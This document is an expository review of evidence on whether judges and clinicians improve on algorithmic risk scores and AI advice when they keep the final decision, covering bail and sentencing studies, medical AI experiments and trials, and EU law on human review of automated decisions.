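These interim results cover around 40% of the enrolled cases. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. Cash bail counts as correct if the defendant would have committed a crime on a signature bond, whether or not the bail stopped him. In the first counts, 53 of the 238 people in the group without the PSA who had to post cash still committed a new crime.

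### Where the algorithm did better

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained their own algorithm on past bail cases, building many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They asked what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

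The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict one would have jailed, and if the court assigns cases at random, the two face similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the lenient judge's cases to estimate how many of the strict judge's prisoners would have behaved if released. They tried a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

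In these simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as before, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe several errors by the judges, who released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Judges also seem to have given the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

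A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. The model kept their general habits but dropped the variation from one case to the next, so much of that variation must have been noise. But Rambachan later reanalysed the same data and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes and found a clear gain from replacing judges' decisions only where such mistakes occur. Whether replacing every decision would help depends on the policy-maker's preferences.

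Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm the judges weren't using. Angelova and colleagues studied overrides directly, in a large mid-Atlantic city that had given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode more than half of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

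A judge can disagree with a recommendation because she is more lenient than whoever set the cut-off, which isn't an error of prediction. Angelova and colleagues account for this by comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they compare misconduct among those defendants with their estimate for the 85% whom the algorithm scores as safest. Any gap then comes from which defendants she chose to release.

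On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and nearly 70% would have done better by picking their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, which would be about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

### What the better judges knew

The better judges were similar to the others in background, politics and years on the bench, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They also made similar use of the facts available to the algorithm.

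The judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have, such as signs of mental illness or a note on the case report that the defendant might threaten a witness. Angelova and colleagues tested this by modeling each judge's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges did better than their models, so whatever they added was useful, but the other judges did worse than theirs.

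The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors on the report, which predict more. After hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also became more likely to jail low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they gave race and other demographic facts far more importance than the better judges did when setting money bail. The better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

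All the judges had the extra information on the case reports, but most of them made worse decisions with it. The estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show which ones use the veto well, so it would be hard to fix the problem by reserving the veto for those judges.

### Why the trial and the override study disagree

The judge in Dane County seemed better than the risk score, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were worse than the score. Differences between the two studies could explain much of the contrast.

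The most important difference is probably strictness. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. A stricter rule will impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. The trial tested the recommendation with the county's cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge did. The PSA might therefore rank defendants better than the Dane County judge does, even though its recommendations did worse in the trial than the judge's decisions. So the trial is good evidence against letting that recommendation decide, but much weaker evidence that the judge predicts better than the score.

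The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the judge had a sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from both lawyers. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had less to add to the risk score. They generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted under five minutes, and almost never included the prosecutor.

The tools also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues built a more complex algorithm than any court in these studies was using. That may not matter much, because Angelova and colleagues found that their city's simple points system predicted almost as well as an algorithm like Kleinberg's. Results also depend on the judges. We can learn little from a trial in one county about how much judges vary, and a court that happened to have one of the better judges would produce results like Dane County's.

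The trial relies on very few assumptions but has wide margins of error. The override study has twenty times as many cases, but its result depends on using lenient judges' records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. It also assumes that judges care only about misconduct, as the law there requires. Judges with other aims could look like bad predictors even if they pursued those aims competently.

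### Who gains when judges depart from the score

Sentencing judges may consider blame, deterrence and the chance of reform as well as the risk of another crime. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to put risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. It did so to send fewer of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders to prison, by allowing them to receive alternative sentences.

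Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to risk scores. An earlier working paper with the same title reported longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But the published study detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations too often and too systematically, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

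Young defendants gained most visibly from these departures. Youth raises the score because it predicts reoffending, but judges were systematically lenient with young people. A judge who is lenient because she thinks a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old has not made a prediction error, even though her decision would look like a bad override by the standard of the bail studies. Stevenson and Doleac read the pattern as a sign that judges had objectives other than preventing reoffending, and the score measures only the risk of reoffending.

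The same discretion worked against Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, while being Black predicted longer ones. In her abstract for *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), Stevenson describes racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

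A simulation suggests that if Virginia's judges had followed every recommendation, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature wanted roughly this trade-off. The simulation assumes that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Selective labels make that assumption risky, because the two groups may differ in ways the score doesn't capture.

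Kentucky's bail reform fell even further short of its intended effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the tool. A legislature that adopts risk scores to reduce jailing but leaves judges the last word may therefore get only a small part of the reduction it planned.

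### Blame and anchoring

A recommendation can still change a decision without improving the judge's prediction. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky's courts had used risk assessments since 1976 but added explicit recommendations only later. This allowed Albright, an economist at the bank, to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the risk information. In cases near the cutoff, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail 30–40% more common.

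Albright's explanation is that the recommendation makes mistakes less risky for the judge. If a man commits a crime after the judge releases him, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. This is the reverse of the moral crumple zone, since the machine absorbs some of the blame. The finding is compatible with Kentucky's disappointing 4 points, because a large effect on borderline cases can be small overall.

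Scores may also influence what people believe. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. An experiment tested it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many state courts use. In the experiment, 225 paid online workers read short profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and predicted which of them would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Workers who saw its scores were right 51.0% of the time, and those who didn't were right 54.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group saw the scores and a warning about possible racial disparities, modelled on the one that Wisconsin's Supreme Court called for in the Loomis case. They were right 53.5% of the time.

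A follow-up experiment suggests that the workers didn't ignore the scores. One group saw scores three points below the real ones and another saw scores three points above, within the limits of the ten-point scale. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 5.96. So a score can shift people's judgement considerably without making it more accurate.

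Risk scores may sway judges less than they sway crowdworkers who have only one paragraph to go on. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who could hear the call and look up the records, resisted at least some of the faulty scores. In Dane County, the judge went against the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where he saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court studies show no sign of over-reliance, and the fading influence of the Virginia scores supports their conclusion. But frequent disagreement doesn't rule out anchoring. A judge might have demanded $500 without the score and $1,000 with it, and a study that records only whether the judge chose signature bond or cash bail would show no difference.

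### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested replacing the judge with a language model. They gave Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in April 2024, the facts about each defendant that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge and would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail, overall and in every subgroup. Differences in mistaken releases were generally not significant.

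The result was already in the October 2024 draft, and newer models might do better. But the judge also had the police officer's account and whatever the lawyers said in court, and a more capable model given the same few facts would still lack that information. The model decided alone, so the test doesn't show how a judge would do with one as an adviser.

The analysis would be fairly easy to repeat. The researchers have published their data, and their method works for any system that can produce a recommendation for each past case, whether or not the judge saw that recommendation. Anyone who proposes a newer model for bail decisions could test it on the same 1,891 cases before a court uses it with defendants.

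## What have clinicians done with the last word over machine advice?

Researchers who show doctors an old case usually know the right answer, whereas nobody can find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. The researchers can therefore count separately how often doctors with a veto accept wrong advice, which is the error most warnings about medical AI describe, and how often they reject right advice. Several studies found that clinicians rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

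Average accuracy hides the difference, because good advice can correct a doctor in one case and bad advice can mislead her in the next. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that keep the errors apart:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the doctor's first answer was wrong and the machine's was right. It is the share of those cases in which she switches to the machine's answer.
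- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which her first answer was right and the machine's was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she keeps her own.

The first rate measures how often a doctor adopts correct advice, and the second how often she resists wrong advice. A doctor who always follows the machine's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never does scores the reverse. Appropriate reliance would mean 100% on both. Researchers can calculate the rates only if they record the doctor's answer before she sees the machine's.

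### Forty-six physicians and a language model

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant passages to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the passages it cites. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own.

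Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The counts show where the gain came from (the last two rows follow from the published totals by subtraction):

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 64.3% adopted right advice |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 64.6% resisted wrong advice |
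| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | |

Although the two rates are almost equal, physicians failed to adopt right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for bad advice 17 times, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues consider the second error more dangerous. That makes sense if the concern is harm introduced by the machine, but the wrong treatment is just as bad for the patient when the mistake is the doctor's own.

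CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. They corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but rejected 67 of its right answers. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have been right 94% of the time. The physicians therefore had useful knowledge that CORA lacked, but they couldn't reliably tell when to use it.

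The study can't show how much of the 12-point gain came from the language model. Every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so seeing the question a second time may have helped. Reading the guideline passages may have helped too. The study used Llama-4 Scout, a fairly modest model that a clinic can run on its own computers. On a larger set of similar questions, CORA with GPT-5 was right 93% of the time.

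### Why the same citation helps and harms

The physicians' ratings of the citations predicted what they did next. When a physician judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, she was more likely to adopt right advice but much less likely to resist wrong advice:

| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
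| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

One cue can do both because it affects only the physician's willingness to give up her own answer. She doesn't know whether CORA is right, so if a citation makes her readier to switch, she will switch more often both when CORA is right and when it is wrong. The citation made physicians much more willing to switch but did little to help them tell right advice from wrong. With apparent support, they abandoned their first answer in 77% of the cases where they should have and in 65% of the cases where they shouldn't have.

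A cue like this is useful only to the extent that it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In the cases where it mattered, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. A passage can't really establish a wrong answer, but it can seem to support one if it is about the right disease or drug, even when it lacks the evidence that settles the question. A search system is built to find passages on the topic, so its wrong answers will often come with relevant-looking sources too. The lack of apparent support worked better as a warning. When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases.

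These figures have two large limitations. The lower row of the table contains only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated a passage highly partly because the answer had already persuaded them. The researchers propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with supporting, merely relevant, contradictory or missing sources. They also cite earlier work in which people without expert knowledge said they trusted a model's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones.

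Other kinds of explanation have had similarly mixed effects. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI advice. Thirteen tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found they did, six found no effect and two found they made it worse. In three studies, explanations were particularly harmful when the advice was wrong, because they led more people to accept it.

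### Wrong advice in earlier experiments

Before researchers tested citations as a safeguard, they tested image-based explanations, which are meant to show users what an AI system was responding to. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases with an AI system's help. When the system had a systematic bias, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also received image-based explanations, but these did not significantly protect them from following the bad advice.

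Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much bigger effect among 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the researchers suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious it looks, which the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers went from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

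AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. This failure differs from the one in Dratsch's experiment because the readers had no wrong answer to reject.

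In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Some of what looks like automation bias may just be how doctors treat a colleague's opinion when they are unsure.

A randomised trial from 2025 tested how physicians trained in AI literacy respond to bad machine advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. One group saw the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to Sánchez, the second group reasoned less accurately. So the training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it included no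 untrained physicians, who might have done worse still.

### Good advice that clinicians leave unused

The experiments with planted errors were designed to detect when people accepted wrong advice. Other studies gave clinicians a capable model and looked at how much their answers benefited from its ability.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4 as well as the usual reference works. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those impressions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

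*First, do NOHARM* (2025) also found only modest gains when physicians had an AI assistant, and they still did worse than the best models alone. It examined the conversations and found that physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the assistant on average. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their answers. If they had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant.

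Sánchez suggests that this kind of help goes to waste because it is hard to check. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it. But to check a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient, a physician has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach it, so if she can't do that reasoning well, she will also struggle to judge the advice. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why access to a much better model helped the physicians in Goh's trial so little.

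Clinicians tend to perform worse than the machine alone, even when its advice clearly helps them. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) re-analysed two studies with 8,723 readings in six clinical settings. It scored each probability p that a clinician or model gave as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, so a higher score means a more accurate probability. In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted clinicians but lower than the model alone. Some of the shortfalls were small. For melanoma, assistance raised the clinicians' average score by 0.084, to 0.021 below the model's, a gap of only about two standard errors.

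The broadest clinical evidence comes from *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data from 52 empirical studies. It found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve synergy (called full complementarity in this literature). *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a hospital physician in the Hindustan Times, gives figures from an analysis of 52 studies, presumably the same one. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, fewer than half of the teams beat both parties working separately, and some did worse. The share that beat both is uncertain, since "fewer than half" could still be a good many. These results agree in direction with what Vaccaro and colleagues found across all kinds of tasks.

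According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams in the 52 studies also did better when clinicians considered the case and the machine's output at the same time than when the clinician or the machine handed over to the other.

### Do experts use the veto better?

Dratsch's most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, yet they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The wider evidence on expertise is less tidy. Jackson and colleagues found that 34 of their 45 studies had looked at it in some way, usually by comparing specialists with trainees or by counting years of practice:

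| What the studies compared | Findings |
|---|---|
| Gain in performance from AI | Similar in 9 studies, larger for non-experts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
| Trust in AI and perceived helpfulness | Lower among experts in 4 studies, no relationship in 1 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | Lower among experts in 5 studies, no clear relationship in 5 |

Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Together, these findings suggest that experts are somewhat harder to persuade, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. Counting studies is a crude measure, though, because it gives small and large studies equal weight, and the studies defined experts differently.

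Non-experts can gain more than experts from machine advice even if they use it no better. Suppose a trainee is right in 60% of cases, a specialist in 90% and the machine in 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that both doctors accept the machine's correction 65% of the time when they are wrong and it is right, and keep their own answer 65% of the time when they are right and it is wrong. The trainee's accuracy rises from 60% to about 81%, because she has many errors for the machine to correct. The specialist's rises only from 90% to about 93%, but that makes her more accurate than the machine alone. A hospital that measured only the improvement would conclude that the trainee worked better with the software than the specialist did, even though the software alone would be more accurate than the trainee using it.

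Clinicians' confidence can matter as much as their skill when they use machine advice. Jackson and colleagues report a study in which more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. In a Google experiment with simulated patients, nurse practitioners and physician associates, who have less training, did better with an AI system's help than primary care physicians did. The physicians were more confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans but no more accurate, and sometimes less so.

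### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests rather than from clinicians treating patients. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had scripted the "AI" advice themselves.

Experiments that use written cases, known as vignettes, may underestimate how useful a clinician's veto is in practice. A doctor in a clinic can justify a veto with information the machine lacks, by examining the patient again or asking another question, but in most vignettes the clinician and the machine have the same information.

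The experiments also contain far more machine errors than a working product should make. The machine was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in one experiment and on half of the cases in another. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. A radiologist who sees that many mistakes might grow suspicious, whereas one whose software has been right for months might have stopped looking for them. Participants may also take less care than they would with a patient, because a wrong answer on a vignette hurts no one.

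The most serious gap in the evidence is what happens to patients. A bad recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it, nobody catches the mistake later, and the patient would have done better otherwise. Vignettes end before any of that happens. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a count of 4,609 published studies of language models in medicine. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Accident reports don't fill the gap. Of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, 16% described actual harm, but nobody knows how often clinicians used the devices without incident.

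### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the visit notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o for advice. The clinical officer could use or ignore the advice.

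In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The advice was mostly good, and almost all of it followed local guidelines. Some mistakes occurred because the model lacked local context. It interpreted "FGC", a note that the patient was in fair general condition, as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although readings are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

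In 115 visits, the panel found a potentially harmful recommendation from the tool. Clinicians put all or part of it into their final notes in 67 of those visits (58%). The panel also found safety problems, such as a wrong drug or a missed diagnosis, in 547 of the clinicians' own first drafts. The tool led clinicians to remove all or part of the risk in 118 of these (22%). In 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool.

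The type of error in the advice explains at least part of the gap between 58% and 22%, so the gap is weak evidence that clinicians were drawn to the worst advice. When the researchers reviewed the recommendations that the panel had called major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, for instance where the model had endorsed a wrong treatment already in the clinician's draft. A clinician "follows" that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice about a mistake requires her to admit the mistake and rewrite her plan. The panel's judgements also varied, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. In follow-up, the researchers found no patient injured by the harmful advice, but the study had no comparison group.

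A randomised trial in 2025 then tested a version of the tool that ran automatically while the clinician typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detected. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

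Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Its results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller benefit.

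The experts who rated the notes of 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no difference in whether patients got the right antibiotics or needless malaria drugs. But a real improvement in diagnosis could also fail to show up in the main outcome, because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there were few failures to prevent.

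The most direct evidence on how clinicians use the last word comes from 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. The expert panel considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

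At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been to advice that the panel considered safe, and at least 521 came from clinicians who had followed the advice only partly or not at all. In these clinics, good warnings that clinicians didn't fully act on were a much bigger problem than bad warnings that they followed. The panel judged from records, which may have left out things the clinician knew, such as that the patient couldn't pay for a test, but such reasons are unlikely to account for hundreds of cases.

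The clinical officers kept the final decision in both arms of the trial, so the trial shows roughly what the tool added to their judgement. It can't show whether patients would have done better or worse if a red alert had been harder to dismiss.

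## Why do laws reserve the last word for people, and do such rules work?

The evidence from courts and clinics supports a human veto in some settings and counts against it in others. Lawmakers mostly haven't waited for that evidence. In Europe and parts of the United States, they require a person to take part in certain classes of decisions, whether or not she would do better than the machine. They do this partly for accuracy, but also for reasons that would still apply if the machine were more accurate than any human reviewer. Whatever the reason, the requirement runs into difficulty when the reviewer is nominal, meaning that she has the right to overrule the machine but signs whatever it produces.

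### What a person adds besides accuracy

Software can't lose its licence or stand trial, so people want someone who can be held responsible for the decision. In a focus group for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians accepted that they were responsible, but pointed out that they don't control how the software is designed or how it works. A review of earlier research, *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians are responsible when AI fails.

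A nominal reviewer gives the patient a name to put on a complaint, but a reviewer who never looked at the image can't say what went wrong. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites two conditions for meaningful human control, set by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must trace back to someone who understands her role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. A reviewer who signs without looking doesn't meet the second condition. If the patient only needs compensation, the law could make the hospital liable for every error its software makes, without requiring a reviewer.

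A defendant who goes to jail can also demand reasons, as can a patient whose insurer refuses to pay. A reviewer who hasn't examined the case can only repeat the machine's output. It is less clear that the reasons have to come from a person. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the firm must explain which of the customer's data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), suggests telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, and notes that handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A program can often produce that kind of explanation. Someone still has to defend the choice to count a particular fact against the customer, but that could be the person who designed the assessment.

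The right to appeal supports human review after a decision, which is a weaker requirement than human review of every case beforehand. A bank could let software refuse loans and keep staff for the people who object. But Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning that people may not know AI played a role in a decision about them, and then they have no reason to object. In bail cases, an appeal may also come too late to prevent weeks in jail. And an appeal only repeats the first decision if whoever hears it sees the same score and defers to it.

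Accurate prediction helps least in deciding when to show mercy. However well a risk score predicts reoffending, it can't settle whether a defendant's youth is a reason for leniency, as Virginia's judges often seemed to think it was. A legislature could write leniency for young people into the formula and leave judges less room for prejudice, but a formula covers only the grounds for mercy that somebody foresaw. A reviewer who approves every output never shows mercy, so this argument supports a veto only if judges actually use it.

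Some people hold that a person has a claim to be judged by a person, whatever the outcome. On this view, a criminal sentence is partly a message to the offender about what he did, and he should be able to answer someone capable of understanding him. But honoring the claim can harm the people it is supposed to protect, as when a careless judge jails a defendant whom an accurate machine would have released. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds the case for such a right weak and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Letting people choose between a human and a machine would meet part of the objection, although someone desperate for a loan has little real choice. A reviewer who merely signs off on the machine's decision doesn't satisfy the claim, and also misleads the defendant into believing that someone has considered his case.

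Almost all of these reasons call for a person who knows the case and can change the result, but the main laws differ a lot in how close they come to requiring one.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The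 article therefore allows a good deal of delegation as long as a human is available on request.

The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule easily by having a clerk approve each refusal. The Court of Justice made one version of this workaround harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

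The court held that SCHUFA's score could itself be the decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly, because lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost every loan applicant whose score is too low.

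The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing. The bank couldn't give her one either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority rather than formal authority.

The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the lenders' behaviour, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. It seems the same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, and the credit agency may not know which. The judgment also sets no threshold for "strongly". The Dane County judge usually matched the PSA's recommendation even without seeing it, so a high rate of agreement between lenders and scores wouldn't prove influence.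 To measure how strongly a lender draws on a score, a court would need to know what the lender would have decided without it.

By the same reasoning, a mammogram score might count as a decision if a clinic recalled almost every woman above the cut-off. The clinic would then face stricter rules than a bank, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

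The ruling means that SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards that go with it, but it doesn't put a person in charge of credit decisions. The law may change soon. Member states agreed in October on a position for simplifying the data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act focuses on the person overseeing the system. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, some tools for judges and many AI medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign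 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or who the person is. That is a bit harsh, since Article 14 lists what the overseer should be able to do, but it doesn't cover whether she does it. A hospital could probably comply on paper with a radiologist who can override the software but hasn't done so all year. Knowing about automation bias isn't much protection either, since physicians trained in AI literacy were still susceptible to planted errors.

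The Act is most concrete about remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted man's face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The second check may add less protection than it seems to, because two people comparing the same pair of lookalikes will often make the same mistake.

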